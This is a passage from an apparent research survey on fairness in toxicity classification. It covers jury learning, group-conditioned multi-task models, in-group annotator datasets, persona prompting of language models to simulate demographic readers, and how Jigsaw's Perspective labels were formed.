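With majority labels and soft labels, the make-up of the annotator pool determines how much each group's view counts. A group-conditioned model, which predicts how annotators from a stated group would judge a post, lets the developer decide this instead. In the two-post example, a developer could give AAE speakers more than a fifth of the weight and classify both posts correctly. This works only if the model predicts the group's judgement accurately. The developer also has to justify the weights.

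### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer decide which kinds of annotators sit on a simulated jury, usually of twelve. The method has four steps:

1. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. It works like a film recommender, combining embeddings of the text, the individual annotator and the groups that the annotator belongs to.
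2. The developer states the jury's composition, such as six women and six men.
3. The software draws 100 random juries that fit this description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict.

Taking the median limits the effect of an unusual draw or a few badly predicted jurors, but not the effect of an error across a whole group.

Suppose the model gives every juror in the two-post example the average score for their group. A jury with two AAE speakers and ten outsiders scores the harmless AAE post 0.52 and flags it. With three AAE speakers, the score is 0.48 and the post stays up. The software can search for the smallest change in composition that reverses a verdict, which produces a "counterfactual jury". A jury's composition can also depend on the post. In one example, tweets containing "#blm" go to juries with six seats reserved for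 Black jurors.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on the Kumar comments, which annotators had rated from 0 to 4. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that gives one answer per comment. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual ratings:

| Annotators | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
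| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier's error was 0.25 higher for Black annotators than for white annotators, and jury learning cut that difference to 0.05. The difference is between annotator groups, so it doesn't show how either system treats posts by or about Black people. Most of the improvement came from individual annotators' past labels, as a version with only group information had an error of 0.81.

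Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for an imaginary platform, and 16 of their juries were usable. The share of non-white jurors in these juries was 2.9 times the share in the original annotator pool, which was 74% white. On average, a moderator's jury disagreed with the ordinary classifier on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

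The jury's composition probably accounts for only part of the 13.6%. The jury model and the classifier are different models, so they would have disagreed on some comments even if the jury had matched the annotator pool. The figure also doesn't show whether the new decisions were fairer, because it isn't broken down by who wrote the comments or whom they were about.

### Predicting the target group's ratings

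The person who chooses the jurors may not recognise which group a post is about. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues automated this choice with two models. The first, trained on the *Social Bias Frames* data, identifies the group a post targets. The second, trained on the Kumar comments, predicts an annotator's rating from the post and a written description of the annotator, such as "The reader is a 55-64 year old white female". The system then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to the target group.

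The description can include demographics, answers to a survey about online experiences, or both. The survey asked, for example, which kinds of sites people used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. The table shows the average error in predicting individual ratings and the variance among the annotators of each post:

| Information about the annotator | Individual ratings | Variance |
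|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Identification number | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Using both kinds of information reduced the error by 22% for individual ratings and by 33% for variance. For annotators who belonged to the target group, the error in predicting their average rating of a post also fell by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59. On posts that they found at least somewhat offensive, it fell from 0.96 to 0.80.

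Identifying the target is a weak point. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the first model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were racial. When the model identifies the wrong group, the system prioritizes the wrong annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues measured errors in predicted ratings and did not turn the ratings into decisions, so their results don't show whether the method narrows a false positive rate gap or an equal opportunity gap. They suggest sending a post to a human moderator when the target group's predicted rating differs from the majority's. A wrong prediction would then take up a moderator's time, but would not by itself remove a post.

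### Separate components for annotators and targets

The most recent system in this line builds on CondMTL, which models only target groups. CondMTL, introduced in *Same Same, But Different* (Gupta, Lee and colleagues, 2023), has a separate output head for each target group and trains each head only on posts about that group. An ordinary model with several heads would use "I hate men" as a harmless example when training the head for abuse of women, because the post doesn't attack women.

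They tested CondMTL on news-site comments about men, women or both:

| Model | Recall, men | Recall, women | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 23.8% | 23.6% | 0.2 points |
| Ordinary multi-head model | 4.2% | 2.8% | 1.4 points |
| CondMTL | 28.7% | 31.2% | 2.5 points |

Of the three models, CondMTL caught the most abuse but had the largest gap between the two groups. The ordinary multi-head model had a smaller gap only because it missed almost all abuse of both groups. CondMTL also flagged slightly more harmless comments than the separate classifiers did. For example, it flagged 4.1% of harmless comments about men, while the separate classifiers flagged 3.2%.

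CondMTL takes no account of who labelled a post. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, added this information. Their model starts with a list of numbers *h*(*x*) that represents the post *x*, and adds one component for the annotator group *a* and another for the target group *t*:

*z* = *h*(*x*) + *W*ₐ*e*ₐ + *W*ₜ*e*ₜ

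Here *e*ₐ and *e*ₜ are learned embeddings of the two groups, and *W*ₐ and *W*ₜ convert them to the same form as *h*(*x*). Each annotator group has an output head *g*ₐ, and each target group has a head *g*ₜ. Both heads read *z*, and the model adds their outputs before turning them into probabilities:

*f*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *t*) = softmax(*g*ₐ(*z*) + *g*ₜ(*z*))

This gives the probability that an annotator from group *a* would apply the label *y* to a post about group *t*. The annotator head's input *z* includes the target component, so the model can represent an annotator group that is stricter about some targets than others.

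With four annotator groups and four target groups, this design needs eight heads, compared with 16 if every pair had its own. With 30 of each, it needs 60 instead of 900. It also makes better use of scarce labels. The training corpus has only 621 examples in which an Asian annotator labelled a post about Asian people. The head for Asian annotators can be trained on their 3,530 labels, and the head for posts about Asian people on the 7,394 labels for those posts, minus the data the researchers set aside for testing.

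The developer then chooses a weight π(*a*, *t*) for each annotator group's view of posts about each target group. The weights for a target group add up to 1, and the model outputs the label with the highest weighted total:

ŷ = argmax over *y* of Σₐ π(*a*, *t*) *f*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *t*)

The developer can change the weights without retraining the model. In the two-post example, equal weights would raise the attack's score from 0.45 to 0.65.

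Gupta and colleagues tested the model on the hate-speech corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues had analysed, using four racial groups. They gave all the weight to annotators from the target group. One rival was CondMTL. The other, based on the method of Fleisig and colleagues, adds the annotator's group to the text. These are the shares of abusive posts that each model caught:

| Target group | New model | Group added to text | CondMTL |
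|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Black | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Latinx | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| White | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest recall across groups. The new model caught more abuse of every group, but recall improved least for abuse of Black people, where it was already highest. When another model identified the target groups, the gaps were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. That model was right about 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the group.

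The experiment can't test the paper's suggestion that modelling disagreement reduced disparities caused by label aggregation, because all three models learned from individual annotations and none from majority labels. It compares three ways of using information about groups. The training settings may also have favoured the new model. The paper gives a single learning rate of 0.001, 50 times the rate that Gordon and colleagues used to fine-tune a similar language model. Such a high rate could have harmed the model that adds the group to the text, because training changed its language model but left the new model's unchanged.

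A second version of the new model comes closer to testing the effect of aggregation. It combined each annotator group's labels for a post into one label, which removed disagreement within groups. Its equal opportunity gap was also 0.17. Recall was unchanged for the three minority groups and fell only for posts about white people, from 0.57 to 0.54. Combining the labels probably made little difference because few posts had two annotators from the same minority group, so there was little disagreement within those groups to remove.

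The minority groups also had few test examples. If a fifth of the 621 examples for Asian people were in the test set and half of those were abusive, recall for that group would be calculated from about 62 posts. The margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points, twice the 6-point difference between gaps of 0.17 and 0.23. The paper's own margins are much smaller, but they measure variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from having so few posts.

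The smaller gap, if it is real, is in missed abuse, and the paper doesn't report false positive rates by group. Overall precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 0.67 for the version with combined labels, compared with 0.63 and 0.60 for the rivals, so that version did not catch more abuse simply by flagging more posts. But the weights depend on whom a post is about, not on who wrote it. A harmless AAE post about the weather has no target group, so the weights would not give AAE speakers' judgements extra influence. The dialect problem requires a component for the author's group, which Gupta and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

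### Labels from members and non-members

Group-conditioned models need labels from the groups whose judgement they predict, but members of minority groups supply few of the labels in most datasets. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The posts are machine-written statements from the Toxigen dataset, and nearly two-thirds of them also had an invented comment before and after the statement. Three members of the target group and three non-members rated how toxic each post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and ratings above 3 counted as toxic.

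Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these cases, non-members called the post toxic and members did not. Non-members gave higher ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

This differs from Sachdeva and colleagues' finding that Black annotators were more sensitive to comments about their own group. The wording of the question may be one reason, because non-members had to judge harm to other people and some may have judged posts harmful when unsure. Adding the surrounding comments reduced disagreement between members and non-members over posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups.

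Some of the 27.5% would arise even if the groups did not differ. If 70% of people from every background would call a post toxic, the majorities of two random panels of three would still disagree 34% of the time. But the differences in average ratings are statistically significant, so chance doesn't explain everything.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on different labels from this dataset. They measured how often each version matched the members' verdicts on 669 new posts:

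| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Non-members | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and non-members | 74.9% |
| Members | 75.2% |

Training on non-members' labels alone produced most of the improvement, so the model gained much of it by learning the task and the style of the posts. Members' labels added another 2.9 percentage points, or about 19 posts. Their advantage over the majority label was only about two posts.

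An ordinary majority label therefore did about as well as members' labels once members cast half the votes. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a minority needs enough votes on each post more than it needs a special training method. It also suggests that recruiting members of the target group matters more than how the model uses their labels, although Suvarna and colleagues did not test soft labels or per-annotator models.

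Training on members' labels raised accuracy for every group, but unevenly. The original model's accuracy ranged from 53.0% on posts about LGBTQ+ people to 72.0% on posts about women. After this training, it ranged from 67.6% on posts about Latino people to 85.0% on posts about women. The gap between the best and worst groups fell only from 19.0 to 17.4 points. Accuracy counts missed abuse and false alarms together, so these figures don't show whether the model missed less abuse or raised fewer false alarms.

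### Whether group membership predicts judgement

Critics of these models warn of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, Black annotators may on average rate a kind of post more harshly than other annotators do, even though many of them do not.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group information helps a model that already has each annotator's labels. They took a model trained on the Kumar data, with a separate head for each of 5,002 annotators, and added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random in the same design. For women's labels, the average F1 was 62.2 without the extra layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. None of the differences they tested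 was statistically significant for any group.

The experiment covered gender, age, education and sexual orientation, but not race, and the comments were on many subjects. The researchers expect group information to help more when the comments are about the annotators' own groups, the case that matters most here.

A later study that did include race, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), trained Llama 3 to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and chatbot conversations rated for safety. Adding annotators' age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. Adding each annotator's identification number improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the number alone. Neither gave a meaningful improvement for annotators absent from the training data.

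They also found that demographic information improved predictions mainly for annotators with a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. Predictions did not consistently improve for annotators with common combinations. This suggests the model had mostly learned to recognise individuals rather than how groups judge posts.

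This complicates the results of Fleisig and colleagues, who found that annotators' demographics improved predictions but their identification numbers did not. In their data, fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, and they split the data by comment, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. Their model may therefore also have used the descriptions to recognise individuals. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes better use of a description in words than of an arbitrary number, which would explain why the identification numbers did not help.

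One of their results is harder to explain this way. A model given only each annotator's race, the kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as with full demographics. Judging by the reported spread of category sizes, the average annotator shared all three answers with nearly 700 others, so the answers could rarely identify anyone. But training noise could also account for some of the improvement over the 0.88 error with no annotator information. Models given only the annotator's gender or education did worse than that, with errors of 1.0, even though a model can learn to ignore an unhelpful answer.

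The case for jury learning doesn't depend on demographics improving predictions. A model can predict each annotator's vote entirely from that person's past labels. The developer then uses demographics only to decide whose predicted votes count, for example by giving Black annotators half the seats on a jury. The software also shows where each juror falls within their group's range, so a developer can see when the group is divided. Fleisig and colleagues similarly predict the variance in target-group members' ratings, and suggest extra care with posts that divide them.

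If models can't predict new annotators, a simulated jury represents the people who labelled the dataset, not their wider communities. This limitation matters more when a group has fewer annotators. Jury learning's software rejects any group with too few annotators to fill the jury seats assigned to it.

### Privacy and the burden on annotators

Building a jury requires records of people's race, sexuality or politics, linked to their opinions about offensive posts. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the data, or attacked the model, might recover these details. Fleisig and colleagues add that where a group faces persecution, its members may not be safe identifying themselves.

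Fleisig and colleagues propose asking less intrusive questions. Used alone, an annotator's view on whether toxic posts were a problem predicted ratings about as well as race did. The three-question version still asks about race, but not about sexuality, gender identity, religion or politics. The full set of answers is much less private because it singles out most annotators even without an identification number.

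Survey answers can't fully replace demographics, though. To give LGBTQ+ annotators more weight on posts about LGBTQ+ people, a developer has to know who they are. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that answers correlated with group membership could serve as a partial substitute, which would protect individuals by making it less certain that the chosen jurors belong to the group. The model by Gupta and colleagues offers a different compromise, since it requires each annotator's group but not a record of which labels came from the same person.

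Collecting in-group labels also burdens annotators, who have to read abuse aimed at their own groups. The balanced design of *ModelCitizens* required about 20,000 ratings from members of the groups that the posts were about. Suvarna and colleagues warned participants about the content, gave them a guide to mental-health resources and paid at least $16 an hour for sessions of about 25 minutes, but these measures don't reduce how much abuse annotators read.

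Models that predict a target group's judgement could reduce how often a platform needs to consult the group's members, by identifying the posts on which their view is most likely to change the decision. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using their model to decide when to ask community members, not to replace them. If the model replaced them, a platform could claim to represent a group based on a few people's old labels.

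### Whose judgement should count

Choosing the weights is a political decision that can cause harm. Gordon and colleagues note that a developer who selects racist jurors, deliberately or not, will get a racist classifier. Gupta and colleagues similarly warn about weights that favour already privileged groups. A platform could also use a simulated jury to avoid responsibility for its policies, by presenting the verdict of jurors it chose as the community's.

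Defenders reply that people using other methods make the same choice without stating it openly. Counting every annotator equally gives most of the power to whichever group is largest in the pool. For the Kumar comments, the implicit jury was 74% white, though no one had chosen that as the right composition. Gordon and colleagues claim that their procedure is fairer, but not that its outcomes will be. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting affected people challenge it, as lawyers in American courts can object to the improper exclusion of jurors.

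Stating the weights openly doesn't show which weights are right. In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) draw on standpoint theory, a philosophical view that people's social position affects what they are well placed to know. They argue that the relevance of an annotator's identity depends on how it relates to the content. For example, a Muslim annotator may have relevant knowledge about a post on headscarves but no special authority on a post about disability. De-Arteaga later co-wrote the two papers by Gupta and colleagues, and the weights π(*a*, *t*) apply this idea by letting each annotator group's influence vary with the target.

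Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for prioritising a target group: its members probably know more about the harm, and they are the ones who suffer it. The first reason is about accuracy, so if evidence shows that members often misjudge a certain kind of post, their judgements of those posts should count for less. The second is about fairness, and it could justify giving members more say even when they are no better at recognising abuse.

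Neither reason supports a rule that members always decide. Standpoint theorists generally hold that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee insight, and members often disagree. The weights Gupta and colleagues tested also made white annotators the only judges of posts about white people. Those annotators may know the context well, but standpoint theory mainly concerns the knowledge people gain from being marginalised.

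Speakers and targets can also have competing claims. If a Black man teases a woman in AAE, AAE speakers may know best whether the words are friendly, while women may know best whether such teasing drives them out of conversations. The platform could harm him by wrongly removing the message, or her by failing to remove real abuse. Goyal and colleagues used separate rater pools and found that one minority's labels can worsen bias against another, so giving "minority annotators" more weight as a single block would not settle such a case. The platform would have to decide how much each kind of error matters before choosing the weights.

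## Language models prompted to judge as different readers

Developers increasingly use general language models to judge text. A developer can ask a model to judge a post as a Black or Muslim reader would, to try to make up for the shortage of labels from minority groups. Researchers call this sociodemographic prompting and the assigned identity a persona. Personas change models' answers, but on offensive language the changed answers are often further from the real group's.

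### One post, two prompts

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) uses a typical procedure. For the reply "boy shut up, you a mess", the first prompt would show the reply, ask how offensive it is and list five answers, from (A) "not offensive at all" to (E) "very offensive". The second prompt would add only a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are Black." Both prompts stop just before the answer letter, and the researchers record the probability the model assigns to each letter. If the added line shifts probability from D to B, the persona has made the model rate this reply as less offensive.

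A persona prompt leaves the model unchanged and relies on whatever it learned about Black readers from its training text, whereas jury learning trains on real annotators' labels. Prompting is cheap, can be used for any group a developer can name, and spares people from reading abuse. But no step compares the model's answer with what any Black reader thought.

Models prompted without a persona aren't neutral either. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, flagged Arabic religious advice that native speakers had labelled harmless. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models without personas and found that most matched White annotators' ratings better than Black annotators'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that, in most of its comparisons, models were closest to women aged 30–50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

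### Personas for detecting hate speech

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested personas on 1,200 machine-written statements from the Toxigen dataset, about 200 for each of six target groups. An in-group persona belonged to the group the statement was about. An out-group persona belonged to a majority group: White for statements about Black or Mexican people, Catholic for those about Muslims or Jews, straight for those about LGBTQ people, and male for those about women.

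There were two kinds of persona. A shallow persona only names the identity, as in "You are Muslim and a data annotator". For a retrieval-based persona, the software extracts keywords from the post, looks them up on Wikipedia and generates a character with a biography and beliefs. For a post arguing that people born outside the United States should not be allowed to live there, the software searched for "Nativism (politics)", "Xenophobia" and "Immigration to the United States", then generated Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout small-town Catholic who favours stricter border controls.

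The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first number in each cell is the percentage of hateful statements the model missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless statements it flagged.

| Target group | No persona | Shallow, in-group | Shallow, out-group | Retrieval, in-group | Retrieval, out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33.3 / 8.3 | 42.2 / 5.5 | 44.4 / 4.6 | 26.7 / 12.0 | 17.8 / 11.1 |
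| Mexican | 62.1 / 3.1 | 69.9 / 3.1 | 72.8 / 3.1 | 46.9 / 4.3 | 45.9 / 2.1 |
| Muslim | 47.8 / 5.1 | 58.6 / 5.1 | 61.3 / 4.0 | 59.5 / 6.1 | 70.2 / 2.0 |
| Jewish | 49.5 / 17.4 | 60.2 / 8.6 | 60.2 / 9.7 | 51.6 / 16.1 | 62.4 / 12.0 |
| LGBTQ | 59.6 / 2.8 | 64.9 / 1.9 | 74.5 / 1.0 | 37.2 / 6.7 | 31.9 / 22.8 |
| Women | 45.7 / 3.5 | 59.8 / 1.8 | 68.5 / 1.8 | 31.5 / 5.3 | 50.0 / 3.5 |

For all six groups, prompts with no persona had a higher F1 than those with a shallow in-group persona, which in turn had a higher F1 than those with a shallow out-group persona. Gajewska and colleagues emphasise the advantage of in-group over out-group personas, but the differences between the two were small in some cases, and any shallow persona made Gemini miss more hate. The reported rates imply that 90 of the statements about Black people were hateful, of which Gemini missed 38 with the Black persona, 40 with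 the White persona, and 30 with no persona.

Retrieval-based personas did better. With an in-group persona of this kind, F1 rose above the no-persona score for four groups, most for LGBTQ people (from 0.669 to 0.781), but fell for Muslims (from 0.715 to 0.637) and slightly for Jews. The gains may not come from the in-group identity, since the White persona had a higher F1 than the in-group persona on statements about both Black and Mexican people. Building a persona from articles on xenophobia also gives the model a strong hint about the post's purpose. The study did not include a prompt with the same background but no identity, which would be needed to test whether the identity helped.

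Personas also did not close the equal opportunity gap, which was 28.8 percentage points without a persona, 27.7 with shallow in-group personas and 32.8 with retrieval-based ones. But the false positive rate gap narrowed from 14.6 points to 6.8 with shallow in-group personas and 11.8 with retrieval-based ones, mainly because Gemini flagged fewer harmless statements about Jews.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had a higher F1 with retrieval-based in-group personas than with out-group ones for four of the six groups, but with in-group personas it still missed 42% to 79% of hateful statements. The paper reports no result for this model without a persona, so it doesn't show whether personas helped.

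All these error rates treat the labels of Toxigen's crowdworkers as correct, so they can't show whether a persona matched its own group's view.

### A changed verdict and a faithful one

Gajewska and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a persona changes the verdict, but not the claim that the new verdict is closer to the group's own. A researcher can check the first claim by running the prompt with and without the persona. Checking the second also requires labels from members of the group on the same posts, preferably several per post. Labels that could test it on this kind of statement already existed, since Suvarna and colleagues had collected ratings from members of all six groups.

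Occhipinti and colleagues score the second claim directly. Their similarity score is based on the Wasserstein distance. It runs from 0, when the model's probabilities and the group's ratings are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they match. The effect of a persona is

Δ*s* = *s*(with persona, group) − *s*(without persona, group).

One example is a Reddit comment criticising male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four women rated its offensiveness 1, 1, 3 and 5, an average of 2.5. Llama 70B's average prediction was about 3.5 without a persona and 1.2 with a woman persona. Similarity to the women's ratings rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the prediction moved from well above their average to well below it.

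Across 1,500 Reddit comments, personas did worse than that. The tests included models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots do. For these models, a Black persona lowered similarity to Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness by 0.074, equivalent to moving the predictions about 0.3 points further away on the five-point scale. The effect was −0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, and −0.087 for Black women. Larger models were no easier to steer. The next table converts their average shifts to the same scale:

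| Group | Real annotators, compared with everyone's average | Change when tuned models get the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The Black persona shifted the models' ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. The woman persona made the models' ratings harsher, although real women's ratings barely differed from the average. Even a shift in the right direction can leave a model further from the group if its ratings were too high to begin with. The more a persona raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the less similar they became to the group's (a correlation of −0.93).

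Personas can also improve a model's match with people without reflecting how groups differ. Models underestimated how polite people found workplace emails, and most personas raised the models' ratings, which improved the match. But only five of 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. Models without instruction tuning improved with personas for every group, but they matched people less well before personas were added.

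Each comment had only about eight ratings, so the figures for Black annotators often rest on one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their group comparisons with measures less sensitive to such small numbers of raters. An alternative prompt that gave the model's identity in the first person made the results for tuned models slightly worse.

These tests did not separate comments in AAE from the rest. Gajewska and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Black persona made a model more likely to recognise a reclaimed use of the n-word, which could reduce false positives on AAE. But a persona that makes tuned models rate comments as more offensive overall could just as easily increase false positives.

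### Results vary by model and by attribute

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) used the same Reddit comments but compared each model's single answer with the group's average rating. They asked nine models how offensive "a Black person" would find each comment. Relative to a prompt that named no group, this wording significantly reduced the error for three models, significantly increased it for three and did not clearly change it for the other three. The changes ranged from a decrease of 0.18 points for GPT-3.5 to an increase of 0.31 points for a version of Mistral.

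GPT-3.5's improvement is less useful than it looks because the model failed to give a valid rating for 71% of comments when the prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. GPT-4 always answered, but naming the group did not significantly change its error.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) report the most favourable results for simple prompts in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*. They tried every combination of eight annotator traits on the Kumar comments, using five fairly small models, and measured agreement beyond chance with a weighted kappa. Four models scored higher than they did with no demographics in the prompt. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and politics, and Qwen's rose from 0.157 to 0.294 when it gave age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion.

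Eight traits make 255 possible combinations, so picking the best one for each model will overstate the benefit. The best combination differed between models, and giving all eight traits was never best. On the Reddit comments, three of the five models did not improve with any combination. A developer would therefore need labels from real annotators to find out which traits to put in the prompt.

### Asking for a percentage

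A developer can ask a model what share of a group would object to a comment, instead of giving the model an identity. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, did this for 120 comments and compared the estimates with direct ratings from an average of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people per comment. For women's views, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

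This is the best evidence that a prompted model can stand in for a group, though the accuracy of so few labels is easy to match. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. The average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically miss that figure by about 24 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/4). An estimate this rough is still useful when the alternative is three annotators from outside the group.

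Because women and men agree about most comments, a model that estimated how people in general would react could have low error for both groups without capturing how they differ. Amin and colleagues therefore correlated the difference between two groups' ratings of each comment with the difference between the model's estimates for those groups. For women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people estimating their own group's views, a difference that was not significant. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for the human estimates and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models. Estimates for chatbot conversations were also generally less accurate for smaller racial groups, including Black annotators.

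Asking models to reason before answering sometimes made their estimates less accurate. One comment included "MEN ARE TRASH", and 89% of non-binary annotators called it toxic. Qwen3 32B estimated 42%, after reasoning that the comment did not target non-binary people. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, meaning that the model applies a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people react.

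### Fine-tuning on real annotators

Fine-tuning trains the language model on labels from real people, which gives it information that the prompt lacks. Orlikowski and colleagues found that including demographic details had inconsistent effects on a prompted model. The details did help a fine-tuned model, but mainly by letting it identify annotators it had already seen. On texts that annotators disagreed about, fine-tuning with each annotator's ID number brought the predicted spread of ratings closest to the real one.

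Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on the hate-speech corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues analysed and on the Reddit comments. These are the changes in AUC, in points out of 100, from adding annotators' demographics:

| Model | Hate-speech corpus | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | −2.2 | −6.9 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | +1.8 | −8.1 |
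| Qwen2 7B, prompted | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | +0.6 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | +0.5 | +2.4 |

Adding annotator demographics lowered the scores of prompted models in five of six comparisons and raised those of fine-tuned models in all four. The models are small, and the one that gained most started from a low score of 61.4. On the hate-speech corpus, where the test used new annotators as well as new comments, fine-tuned models gained only about half a point.

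Cai and Zafarani also shuffled the demographic details among annotators to check whether a simpler classifier had learned anything real about groups. On one favourable split of the data, AUC was 64.7 with text alone, 64.5 with shuffled details and 66.0 with the real ones. The real details helped most when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) report much larger gains from giving a trained classifier detailed combinations of traits. Its F1 for predicting individual hate-speech labels was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a per-annotator model and 0.415 for a text-only classifier. But the text-only classifier was trained on majority labels and the other two on individual ones, so comparing it with the trait-based classifier mixes the effect of demographics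 with that of keeping disagreement. Most annotators also appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have used the traits to recognise individuals, and the result doesn't show that it could predict the judgements of group members whose labels it hadn't trained on.

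## Evidence from deployed toxicity classifiers

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, offers a large but imperfect test of soft labels. Early on, its developers worked with the share of raters who found a comment toxic. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners have used the service, almost two billion times a day. Outside researchers have since found both dialect and identity bias in its scores, which suggests that soft labels are not enough to prevent either.

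### How Jigsaw formed its labels

Jigsaw described its labelling in developer documentation, reproduced in ModsysML's *Google*, a guide for users of another moderation tool. Between three and ten crowdworkers judged whether a comment was toxic, and the share who said yes became its soft label, so six out of ten gave 0.6. *Not All Asians are the Same* (2022) and *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) give the same rule with the same example, so they probably repeat the documentation rather than confirm it independently.

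*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes an early procedure in which at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. In the brief for a later public competition, Jigsaw wrote that it had tried to handle raters' different standards by taking a majority vote, and acknowledged that this discards information.

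Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset, with about 1.8 million training comments from news sites, stores toxicity as a value between 0 and 1. But according to the data card for Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, the competition built on it scored entrants against a yes-or-no target. A comment counted as toxic if its value was at least 0.5.

In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that predicts a value between 0 and 1. They trained it with cross-entropy on 38 million human-labelled records, but they don't specify whether they used soft or majority labels, and cross-entropy works with both. At launch, the model served only ten newly added languages and did not replace the existing English model, so the paper provides little evidence about the English scores that auditors examined.

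The documentation makes it likely that Jigsaw trained its main toxicity models on shares. No source confirms this for every English version.

The competition's "at least half" rule also differs from a true majority vote because a two–two tie counts as toxic. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analysed 1.25 million Civil Comments posts, 66% of which had four raters. If 40% of people would call a comment toxic, at least two of four random raters will do so 52% of the time. A classifier that learned the binary labels perfectly would therefore score the comment 0.52 and flag it at a threshold of 0.5, while one that learned the share of raters would score it 0.40 and leave it up. At that threshold, soft labels would protect harmless comments that between about 39% and 50% of people misread as toxic. Raising the threshold to 0.69 for the classifier trained on binary labels would protect them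 too.

### Whether a score of 0.8 means eight people in ten

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, pointing out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which no real forum resembles.

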